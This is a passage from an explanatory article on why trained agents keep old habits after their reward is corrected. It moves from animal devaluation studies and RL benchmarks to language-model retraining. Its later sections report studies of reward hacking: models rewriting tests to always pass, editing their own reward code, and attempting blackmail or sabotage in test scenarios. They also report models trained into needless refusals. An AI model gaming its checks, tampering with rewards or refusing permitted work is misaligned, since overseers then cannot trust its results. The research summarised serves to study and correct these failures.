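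Experimenters have to run the test without delivering food, because if each press delivered the devalued food, the animals could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. When no food arrives, they have to combine two things they learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food makes them ill. Animals also press less whenever food stops arriving, so experimenters need a comparison group whose food they did not pair with illness.

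Habits can also form without long training. On a variable-interval schedule, a press produces a reward only after a varying time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra reward. Smith and Graybiel report that animals trained this way can become insensitive to devaluation fairly early, whereas schedules that give a reward after a number of presses tend to keep them sensitive for longer.

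Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of long training in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. Long training therefore doesn't reliably make people's choices insensitive to their outcomes, at least over the training times volunteers will accept.

An animal that keeps pressing the lever may still have learned that the food is bad. Smith and Graybiel review experiments that disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, or the infralimbic cortex, near the front of the brain. Animals that would normally have ignored the devaluation then responded to it. In some cases the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex only temporarily, which suggests that the animals already had the knowledge they needed and were not using it. This is the closest parallel in animals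 to a robot with a corrected critic and an old policy, but it is a loose one because the animal may know what the lever produces without having a corrected value for pressing it.

A habit can also seem to disappear and then return. As rodents practiced running a maze, neurons in the dorsolateral striatum became most active at the start and end of each run. The pattern faded when experimenters removed the rewards and returned almost fully formed when they restored them.

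### A cached value or a repeated action

The animal may keep pressing because it acts on a cached value, an estimate of how good pressing is that it learned from past rewards. Getting sick lowers the value of the food, but the estimate for pressing changes only when the animal presses and experiences the result. The equivalent in the robot is a critic whose estimate for the action is still out of date.

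The other explanation is that repetition alone strengthens the habit. A simple version stores a strength H(s, a) between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation and updates it after every choice:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(taken − H(s, a))

Here "taken" is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the others, α is the learning rate, and the rule has no reward term. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its past behavior predicted that action.

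Delivering the spoiled food after each press would help separate the two explanations, because a cached value would then fall towards its new level, while a habit based purely on repetition would not. Suppose, for example, that the robot picks its route with probabilities equal to these strengths, and that the strength for the key is 0.99. That strength rises by 0.01α on 99% of trips and falls by 0.99α on the other 1%, so the changes cancel on average, regardless of the reward from either route.

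Such a habit can weaken only if something else makes the robot act differently. If a planner sent the robot straight to the door every time, the strength for the key would fall below one half after seven trips at α = 0.1.

The correction lag has a different cause from either of these. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, reward builds the habit and can undo it, but the old action can remain likely after the critic has the right value. All of these mechanisms would produce continued pressing, so the standard test can't show which one is responsible.

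### A dopamine signal for repetition

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from mice that brains learn from repetition. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger that many theories of learning link to reward prediction errors, in two parts of the striatum.

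Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to rewards, and the response changed when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, but did not change significantly when a reward was unexpectedly large or small.

The signal in the tail of the striatum also changed with experience as an action prediction error should. It shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It grew when they replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the same movement followed an unfamiliar cue.

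To test whether the signal affects learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while the mice were making certain choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make those choices. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the trial where it occurred, and it had no significant effect when delivered at the outcome. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. The dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between a sound and a movement without acting as a reward.

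Greenstreet and colleagues then built a computer model that combined an actor-critic with a store that learns only from action prediction errors. On its own, the store could not learn the task because it repeated its initial random choices. When combined with the actor-critic, it sped up learning, but only once the choices had become consistent.

The researchers also made the actor's preferences decay when reward prediction errors were small. Control of behavior then shifted to the repetition store, while the critic kept its reward estimates. The mice showed a similar shift. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

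In a model like this, a change in reward can correct the critic without changing the repetition store. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that such models can explain insensitivity to devaluation, but their main experiments did not include a devaluation test. They also note that the store indirectly reflects past value, because the mice originally took the stored actions to get rewards. They cite evidence that associations in the corresponding region of the primate brain survive for more than 100 days without reinforcement, so the store may last a long time.

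### A habit without a stored policy

A simulation shows that cached values can produce a similar pattern without a repetition store. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an animal that plans a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond that. The plan is just long enough to cover pressing the lever, going to the food tray and eating. The simulated animal has no stored policy, because it recalculates action values at each step and chooses by a softmax over them.

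The researchers trained the agent for between 1 and 40 sessions, changed the value of eating the food from 1 to −1, and measured how much lever pressing fell. The more training the agent had, the less it responded to the devaluation. They found the same trend when they froze all learning after training and compared agents with and without the devaluation, so new learning during the test does not explain the trend.

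Okitsu and Sakai attribute the trend to a difference in learning speed. The agent soon learns what each action leads to, so its planning can respond to the food's new value. The cached long-term value takes more sessions to develop, and its influence on the choice grows gradually. The agent therefore becomes more habitual without any change to a setting that balances planning against cached values.

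This shows what one mechanism can do when researchers choose action penalties and learning rates to give plausible behavior, but it does not establish that animals work this way. It still makes continued pressing weaker evidence for a separate habit store, because an agent that chooses entirely by calculated values can also respond less and less to devaluation.

### Training terms that copy past actions

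An artificial agent can acquire something close to the repetition habit if its training partly rewards copying past actions. For example, when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, engineers may add an imitation term to keep the agent close to behavior that the data cover. If the recordings show the robot fetching keys, this term keeps pushing it towards the key whatever the critic now estimates. The distillation update, β(q(a) − π(a)), has the same form as the repetition rule, with the recorded choices as its target.

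A penalty for departing from a reference policy works similarly, since it favors earlier behavior whether or not that behavior still earns reward. Such terms often make training more stable, but they are a drawback when the earlier behavior needs to change.

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) uses a related penalty in a theory of habits and tests the theory on a simulated robot. The robot forms a habitual "intention" from what it senses and a goal-directed one that also depends on a goal. Both are probability distributions, and training penalizes the difference between them. To act, the robot averages the two, giving more weight to the one with less variance.

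A confident habit can therefore outweigh a correct plan. Suppose 0 stands for heading to the key and 1 for heading to the door. If the habit is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the plan is centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, their precision-weighted average is 0.1, so the robot still heads almost entirely towards the key.

The habit in this theory ignores the current goal, but it is not value-free, because reinforcement learning also trains the network that produces it. A pure copying term would be closer to the signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice.

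### Changing one reward in an artificial agent

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the logic of these tests to AI agents. Its setup, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), is designed to find out whether an agent plans with a model of its world. The agent can end each episode at T1 or T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the agent learns to go to T1 from almost everywhere. The researchers then reduce the reward at T1 to 1 and let the agent train only in a small area around T1, which it can't leave. Once the agent has learned about the change, it should go to T2 from everywhere outside that area.

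The discount factor determines how much of the route should change. In their grid world the factor is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. Before the change, T1 is better unless it is more than about 23 steps farther away than T2. Afterwards, T2 is better unless it is that much farther away than T1. The grid is 25 squares long, so the best destination switches from T1 to T2 for most squares.

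Next, the agent trains across the whole grid while the researchers regularly check whether it reaches T2 from the middle. Its LoCA regret is its failure rate on these checks, summed over the training steps. An agent that failed every check for 10,000 steps and then passed them all would have a regret of 10,000.

| Agent in the grid world | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full planning | 0 |
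| One-step model, updates only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Two-step model | 24.9 |
| Five-step model | 34.8 |
| Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model | 14.9 |

The models that predict several steps ahead do badly because their predictions depend on how the agent used to behave. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be after one chosen action and one habitual action. If the habitual action leads towards T1, the predictions are biased towards T1. An old habit can therefore be part of an agent's model of the world even when the agent has no stored policy.

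The researchers also tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to build momentum to climb a hill. MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no model, and 0 for ideal planning. MuZero still needed extra training before it changed its route reliably.

MuZero's regret depended on how much random noise the researchers added to its search priors. It was 5,930 with a noise share of 0.1, 2,240 with 0.2, and 4,350 with 0.4. Doubling the simulations from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference. Some of the delay could come from the search neglecting actions with low priors. But noise also changes which experience the agent collects, and van Seijen and colleagues did not determine the cause.

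### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed

Wan and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring an agent to perform nearly optimally from everywhere while it is still training only around T1. They stopped grading agents on the later training across the whole space, because how fast an agent relearns there depends on many things besides planning, such as exploration.

In their grid-world experiments, two planning agents that failed the test earned less after the change than Sarsa(λ), which had not adapted at all. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1. The planners had partly changed their behavior and mostly moved back and forth without reaching either place. A partial correction can therefore be worse than the old habit for a while.

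They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a neural-network model of the world from images. Each controlled a jointed arm that could reach one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt when the reward at T1 fell.

The researchers traced the failures to the learned reward model, which gave the agent wrong rewards to plan with. When the agent kept its old experience in memory, the model went on learning from outdated examples and overestimated the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the memory, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere, including at T2.

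These failures therefore occurred before any correction could reach a policy. This is especially clear for PlaNet, which searches for a sequence of actions whenever it has to act and has no stored policy that could be out of date. DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience that its model generates, but with an incorrect reward model, even a policy that updated instantly would learn the wrong route.

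Later work supports this diagnosis. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes how the agents store experience. When an agent records something new, it deletes only the oldest examples from similar situations, so outdated rewards near T1 disappear while the examples of T2 remain.

With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 performed close to optimally. DreamerV2's estimate for T1 was about 1, the correct value, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary memory. The method also helped a simpler planning agent adapt on Mountain Car, with about 30,000 stored examples instead of 4.5 million.

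DreamerV2's result is mildly encouraging about policy lag. Once its reward model was accurate, its policy changed, even in places the agent had not recently visited. Training on model-generated experience helps because it can update the policy for those places without the agent going there. However, the researchers did not measure how long the policy took to change after the reward model became accurate. The task was also short, requiring about 25 actions to reach a target.

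In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead gave different parts of the world separate models. When rewards change in one place, the agent updates only the model for that place. They report that this also allowed PlaNet and Dreamer agents to adapt. They also proposed harder versions of LoCA, with random variation in the rewards and, in one version, slippery ground around T1 after the change.

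### How long recovery took in 2026

More recent experiments measured recovery times, though for changes in how the world works. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used DreamerV3, a later version of DreamerV2. Their system restarts training when its predictions become unusually inaccurate, and excludes experience from before the change from the new training.

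In one simulation, a walking figure with a randomly chosen joint weakened mostly recovered in under 10,000 steps. In another, the motors in one leg of a four-legged robot ran at a third of their original speed. The robot's gait stabilized after about 5,000 steps on average, compared with 25 million steps of original training, although one run never recovered.

A driving agent was also moved from a simulator to a real model car. Its driving stabilized after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, but its reward was still well below what it had earned in simulation. It needed about 40,000 steps to regain that level.

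These counts are environment steps, so they cannot be compared directly with the robot's correction lag, which is counted in policy updates. The order of events also differed. In the four-legged robot, errors in the value estimates stayed high throughout retraining and began to fall only after the policy and the world model had settled, so the critic was one of the last parts to recover. The correction lag, by contrast, starts when the critic is already right.

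A damaged robot may also be an easier case, because its usual movements make it stumble and small adjustments to them can help at once. The key-fetching robot completes its task every time, and fetching the key slightly differently is no better.

Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, found that agents trained with PPO recovered much more slowly. The researchers made three Atari-style games harder, for example by speeding up falling bombs, and gave the agents a fixed amount of further training.

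| Game | PPO's share of original score after the change | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, faster monkeys | 54% | 66% |
| Seaquest, faster oxygen loss | 46% | 60% |
| King Kong, faster bombs | 38% | 53% |

PPO regained about a quarter of the score it had lost in each game. An agent made of explicit rules, which a language model helped to edit, regained 64% to 79% of its lost score with the same amount of further play. Editing a rule can change behavior in one step, which may explain some of the difference. But the rule-based agent also started with a different policy and much higher scores in some games, and the original scores may have been harder to reach in the changed games.

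Neither experiment changed the reward or timed the critic and the policy separately. They show that recovery can take minutes for some robots and remain far from complete for some game-playing agents, but not how much of the delay is due to the policy.

### Surplus keys and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues tested trained agents without retraining them. Their key-collecting agent moved through randomly generated mazes in which each chest needed a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys the agent found limited its reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

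The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it headed for the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

Collecting surplus keys did not reduce the number of chests the agent could open, but it delayed the reward. Such small losses are hard to train away. If the loss from the robot's detour were only 0.05 instead of 0.5, the softmax-gradient formula would give a correction lag of about 10,800 updates instead of 1,082. Langosco and colleagues showed that the behavior persisted in new surroundings, but they did not train the agent further to correct it, so their result does not show how long that would take.

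The training levels in CoinRun help explain why the agent ran through the end wall, even though its critic's values were highest there. Touching the coin beside the wall ended the level, so moving right and reaching the wall required the same actions. The two goals require different actions beyond the wall, but the agent never trained there. A policy and its critic can thus learn different goals, even though the critic's estimates helped train the policy.

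Training on even a few situations where the aims require different actions can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin. These levels were part of the original training, so the result doesn't show how quickly they would correct an agent that had already learned to ignore the coin.

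### Telling a habit from a goal

An agent that keeps fetching keys may be following a habit or pursuing keys as a goal. An experimenter can help distinguish the two by changing the situation so that they lead to different actions. Psychologists did this with rats in a plus-shaped maze, which Smith and Graybiel also describe. The rats started in the south arm and learned to turn right to reach food in the east arm. The experimenters then started them from the north arm. A rat heading for the place where it had found food would turn left, while a rat repeating its learned movement would turn right, into the west arm. Trained rats often went to the east arm, but overtrained rats might repeat the right turn.

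An engineer could close the robot's usual corridor to the key cupboard and leave a longer one open. If the robot stops at the barrier, it has probably memorized a series of movements. If it takes the longer corridor, it is pursuing the key more flexibly, but that does not prove that it values keys. The agent in the key-and-chest mazes had trained on many different layouts, so it routinely had to find new paths to keys. A policy can learn that skill from reward and keep it after keys have become useless.

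The table lists what each kind of agent would be expected to do in this test and three others.

| Test | Repeats fixed movements | Heads for keys out of habit | Plans to get keys because it values them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the usual corridor | Stops at the barrier | Takes another route, if its training included varied routes | Takes another route |
| Move the key cupboard | Goes to the old location | Goes to the cupboard | Goes to the cupboard |
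| Add a machine that dispenses keys when the robot presses a button | Ignores it | Probably ignores it | Uses it once it has learned what the button does |
| Lower the value of keys in the agent's planner, without retraining | No change | No change | Stops fetching keys |

The button is useful because it played no part in the robot's habit or original training. The engineer would have to show the robot what the button does without rewarding it for pressing, since a reward could create a new habit. If the robot then chose the button whenever that was the quickest way to a key, it would be hard to explain the choice as a repetition of old behavior.

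Lowering the value of keys is the closest match to the animal test, but it works only if the engineer changes the value that the agent uses to plan. If the engineer changed a different estimate, an agent that still valued keys would keep fetching them and appear to act from habit. This is a real possibility because the agent's critic in CoinRun did not predict where the agent would go.

Retraining on the corrected reward is less informative because it should weaken a habit but can also weaken a learned goal. Either could take a long time to weaken if the agent rarely tries anything else.

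## Language models retrained on a corrected reward

Language-model developers regularly face the same problem as the engineer with the robot. They train a model on an automatic measure of quality, find that the model scores well without doing the job (reward hacking), correct the measure and train again. In published experiments, the bad behavior sometimes fades within tens of training steps and sometimes persists after thousands, and a slow policy is only one reason it can persist.

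### What does the critic's job

The language model is the policy. In the simplest view, a prompt is the state and a whole response is one action. A reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, scores each response. Nothing follows the response, so its score is also the action's value, and the reward model can rank any two responses as an action-value critic would. For coding tasks, a program that runs tests often scores the responses instead.

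Some developers add a value network, a state-value critic that estimates future reward from the prompt and the model's response so far. *MONA* (2025), a study of preventing multi-step reward hacking in agents, used one in a coding experiment, with a learning rate ten times the policy's. After the reward is corrected, this network still has to learn the new values from new responses.

GRPO has no value network, only a group average for a baseline, so a corrected grader changes the baseline in the very next batch and the critic's delay disappears. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use the common version that also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

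advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Because of this division, if exactly one trip in a group of eight goes straight to the door, that trip gets an advantage of about 2.6, whether going straight is better by 0.5 or by 0.05. A small improvement therefore need not take longer to learn than a large one, as long as nothing else makes the rewards vary. But the division doesn't help in the 92% of groups where all eight trips fetch the key.

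### A habit kept by the reference policy

Developers often penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy, which may be the model as it was when the current round of training began. Training then maximizes

average reward − B × Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. B, which stood for a baseline in earlier sections, here sets the strength of the penalty.

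*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help. The quantity

R(a) − B ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

must therefore be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp( R(a) / B )

With two actions, the final log-odds of the better one equal its log-odds under the reference policy plus g/β, where g is the reward gap between the two. Suppose the engineer retrains the robot on the corrected reward but uses its current policy, which has the 99% key habit, as the reference. The table uses exact updates with β = 0.1 and g = 0.5.

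| Penalty strength (B) | Share of key trips after complete training | Updates until going straight passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | never |
| 0.2 | 89% | never |
| 0.1 | 40% | about 1,640 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | about 1,235 |
| 0 | 0% | 1,082 |

More training will not help in the top two rows because the policy has already reached the optimum of its objective, so the correction lag is infinite even though the reward is right. B has to be below 0.5/4.6, or about 0.109, to get the robot past even odds. If the detour reduced the reward by only 0.05, B would have to be below 0.011.

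An entropy bonus is the same kind of penalty with a reference that gives every action equal probability, which is why it sped up the robot's correction. The penalty's effect on a habit depends on whether the reference contains that habit. With B = 0.2 and a reference that chooses evenly between the routes, the robot would eventually fetch the key on 7.6% of trips instead of 89%.

The problem is worse when two responses earn the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the best policy then keeps the responses' relative probabilities from the reference, whatever the value of B. They were explaining why trained models lose variety, but the point also applies to corrections. Taking away the reward for an exploit may leave it tied with honest behavior. If the manager removes the lock but does not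 penalize the detour to fetch the key, both routes earn 1.0, and the best policy under the KL penalty still takes the detour 99% of the time.

Rare responses have a similar problem even when they earn more reward. *SAGE* (2026) notes that a rewarded response gains only in proportion to its starting probability. If a better response is a million times less likely than the habitual one under the reference model, its reward must be more than 13.8 × B higher for it to overtake the habitual one.

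A very confident reference can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports tests that narrowed the spread of a reference's actions while keeping its average action fixed, where that average action earned 60% of the best possible return. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the gradients grew explosively, and returns collapsed or stagnated. For a bell-shaped policy, the penalty for moving the average action by a distance d, with the spread σ unchanged, is d²/(2σ²). A reference with a tenth of the spread therefore makes the penalty for the same move 100 times as large.

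### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a policy that has over-optimized one reward model recovers when trained on the next.

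Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, it wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judges chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a fresh reward model on these choices, usually with 70 million parameters, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They measured true reward by the judge's score, which the policy never trained on. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

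In the first round, true reward fell steeply and went negative once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats. When the researchers retrained the reward model on preference data pooled from all rounds and restarted the policy each time, the reward model agreed more closely with the judge with each round, and the policy's true reward rose. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in the fourth.

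How the policy started each round made a large difference.

| Starting point for each new round | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned model | The most robust of the three |
| The last round's policy | Over-optimized again in round two and did not recover; mean true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |
| A blend of the last round's starting and final weights | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue badly over-optimized runs |

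The policy that continued from the previous round trained for 12,000 more PPO steps in rounds three and four, but its mean true reward did not rise above zero. A comparison version combined its preference data in the same way but restarted from the original model, and it improved every round. The reward model recipe therefore cannot explain the failure by itself.

Wolf and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy after prolonged training, which would leave the policy with few alternatives for the new reward model to reinforce. This explanation fits the earlier evidence on entropy collapse, but they did not test it by keeping entropy high in an otherwise identical run. The reference penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because they set B to 0.0001. Even a divergence of 200 nats would subtract only 0.02 from the reward.

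The new reward models may also have been part of the problem. If a policy writes only bad responses, the judge can only compare bad responses with each other, and a reward model trained on those comparisons may never learn to score a good response highly. The researchers mixed in older data, which should have limited this. But the reward models still had better training data in the versions that restarted, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure correction lag.

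The robot example shows how blending could give the mixed result, helping most runs but failing on the worst ones. Neural networks do not blend this neatly, but if blending the weights averaged the action preferences, an even blend of a neutral policy and one with a 99% habit would halve the preference gap from 4.6 to 2.3. This would cut the remaining lag from 1,082 updates to about 144. If the habit were so strong that the better action had a probability of one in a million, the same blend would raise that probability only to 0.1%, and the lag would still be about 10,000 updates.

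Restarting from the original model did best here partly because that model had no exploit to unlearn. But restarting also discards anything useful the policy had learned, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how far continued training can go. They expect blending to catch up with more rounds or larger reward models, and blending did improve substantially with a reward model of 160 million parameters.

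All of these results come from very small models and a simulated judge. The researchers cite earlier work in which policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimization curve, but that work covered a single round, so it is weak evidence about whether a large model can recover in a later one. Human judges would also disagree with one another and make mistakes that a single fixed judge does not.

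### Taking the reward away from a learned exploit

In other experiments, researchers stop rewarding a known exploit and keep training the model. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with language models of about 7 billion parameters that had learned to exploit their reward models. They trained a network to reconstruct a reward that would explain how the exploiting model differed from its predecessor. They then split that reward into features and flagged those that were unusually active in known examples of the exploit.

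One treatment left the flagged features out of the reward and retrained the exploiting model with PPO and a value function. The second also subtracted points for those features. The third used no reinforcement learning. It sampled 16 responses per prompt from the exploiting model, selected the one with the highest penalized reward, and trained the model to imitate that response if it made little use of the exploit. The table gives the results. The refusal results come from a separate case in which the model had learned to be overcautious.

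| Model | True reward | Reward model's score minus true reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Exploit no longer rewarded | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Exploit penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Imitation of its own best responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Removing the reward eliminated about two-thirds of the excess score and a little over half of the needless refusals. Correct refusals of harmful requests did not fall, so the model had not just become more compliant overall. Penalizing the exploit worked better than no longer rewarding it. This is expected, because once padding earns nothing, a padded answer and a plain one may score about the same, leaving little training signal to move the policy from one to the other.

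The remaining exploit could have several causes. Retraining used the exploiting model as its reference and penalized departures from it, which may have preserved some of the habit. The reconstructed reward was only an approximation, and training may have stopped too early. Beigi and colleagues report only the final models' behavior, so their results don't show how fast the exploit faded.

Imitation succeeded using only examples from the exploiting model itself, which still produced good responses some of the time on many prompts. If the model had stopped producing them, there would have been no good responses to imitate or to reward in reinforcement learning.

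*MONA* has some evidence on speed, from a PPO agent in a small grid world rather than a language model. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push only one in, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in every box.

The researchers started training from a policy that always used the exploit. They gave the agent approval at each step, calculated from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. They also stopped later rewards from affecting earlier steps. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behavior. All three runs had similar results.

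The policy was easy to correct in this case because the approval gave each action something close to its correct long-term value, so the agent could learn to fix its first decision before it had fixed its last. Correcting only the final reward would help the policy much less. The exploiting policy also evidently still tried the intended actions often enough to learn from them, which a more thoroughly trained policy might not have done.

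An exploit can also fade quickly and then return. Wu and Tang gave two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, write access to the tests that graded their code. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 for passing every test. From the first step, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked for particular answers, and the models' code failed them. After about 10 steps, the models had mostly stopped rewriting tests and were trying to solve the problems.

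The models solved few of the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated training. This happened in all five runs of each model. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the exploit returned sooner. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model never went back to rewriting the tests.

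The quick retreat shows that a policy can drop a poorly rewarded action in about 10 steps when it still tries alternatives. But the failed rewrites were not a long-rewarded habit, so they should have been easier to drop than the robot's key trips. The policy later returned to the exploit because the new version earned more reward, not because of a leftover habit. To make the correction last, the developers would have needed to stop the tests from rewarding the exploit.

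### When the exploit still pays

In several reports of persistent exploits, the simpler explanation is that the correction did not fully fix the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on newly discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking in clinical counseling and creative writing. But the retrained reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, barely above the original's 78.48%. Overall accuracy could miss an improvement on a few specific exploits, but the result is still weak evidence that the policy ignored a corrected reward. Adding penalties during training as new exploits appeared worked better than retraining.

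*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulated laws and regulations. The researchers added rules to close each loophole that a model found. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, loopholes kept accumulating. In settings based on drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same basic exploit and adapted it to the wording of each new rule. Many of the rules addressed how the exploit looked but left the reward for it in place.

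Correcting the reward also depends on detecting exploits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalizing detected exploits nearly eliminated them but left high rates of exploits the monitor could not detect. An undetected exploit still earns its full reward, so more training will strengthen it.

The extra updates that help an old habit fade during a long correction lag also give the policy more time to find any flaws that remain in the new reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards on new policies, which had no old habits, and they came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. When the researchers trained for much longer than they had while repairing the reward, performance in the blood-sugar task got worse. They suggest training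 a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. An old policy with a strong habit might need far more steps to lose it.

### Corrections that stay near the training cases

A correction can also succeed on the training prompts and fail elsewhere. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with flattery, and some of the models went on to edit the code that computed their own reward. Retraining the models not to exploit the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

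*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to exploit coding tasks and also began to behave badly in other ways, including attempting sabotage. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

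In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a correction spreads in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them on average. They then trained versions of the model on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test scenarios |
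|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test scenarios, but training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate set of automated audits. The version trained on the advice examples did better on an older version of those audits, even though the examples looked much less like the test. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on scenarios like the test ones and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

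This is like the robot with two entrances when spillover is low, and training fixes the east entrance but leaves the west one mostly unchanged. The comparison is loose because most of these experiments used imitation, and because Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came mainly from gaps in safety training, not from a reward for blackmail. But they say that reinforcement learning with the same prompts and suitable rewards had similar effects.

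They also tried choosing training examples with a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF. The result was worse than the 15% in the table. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of good behavior in these scenarios, so here the critic needed correcting as well as the policy.

How fast a correction seems to work depends on the measure used. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on secure code realigned one such model within 35 steps by the main measure, a score based on 44 prompts. Other measures also improved, but some took much longer. This retraining used imitation, so reinforcement learning on a corrected reward would probably take longer.

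A model may also keep a behavior but show it only in certain contexts. In one test in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, the training prompt included a sentence stating that the model could rewrite the test file to accept any answer. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did so almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the hacking almost disappeared, with no change to the reward and no further training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers like this sentence. A developer who retrained a model and then tested it only without the trigger could wrongly conclude that the exploit was gone.

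## Ways to make the correction reach behavior

An engineer who has corrected the critic can change the agent's habits faster than ordinary training would by erasing the old policy, letting the critic choose the actions, making the agent try alternatives, or speeding up the policy's learning. Most of these remedies give the critic more influence over behavior, which helps if the critic is right but makes any errors it still has more harmful.

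### Erasing the old policy

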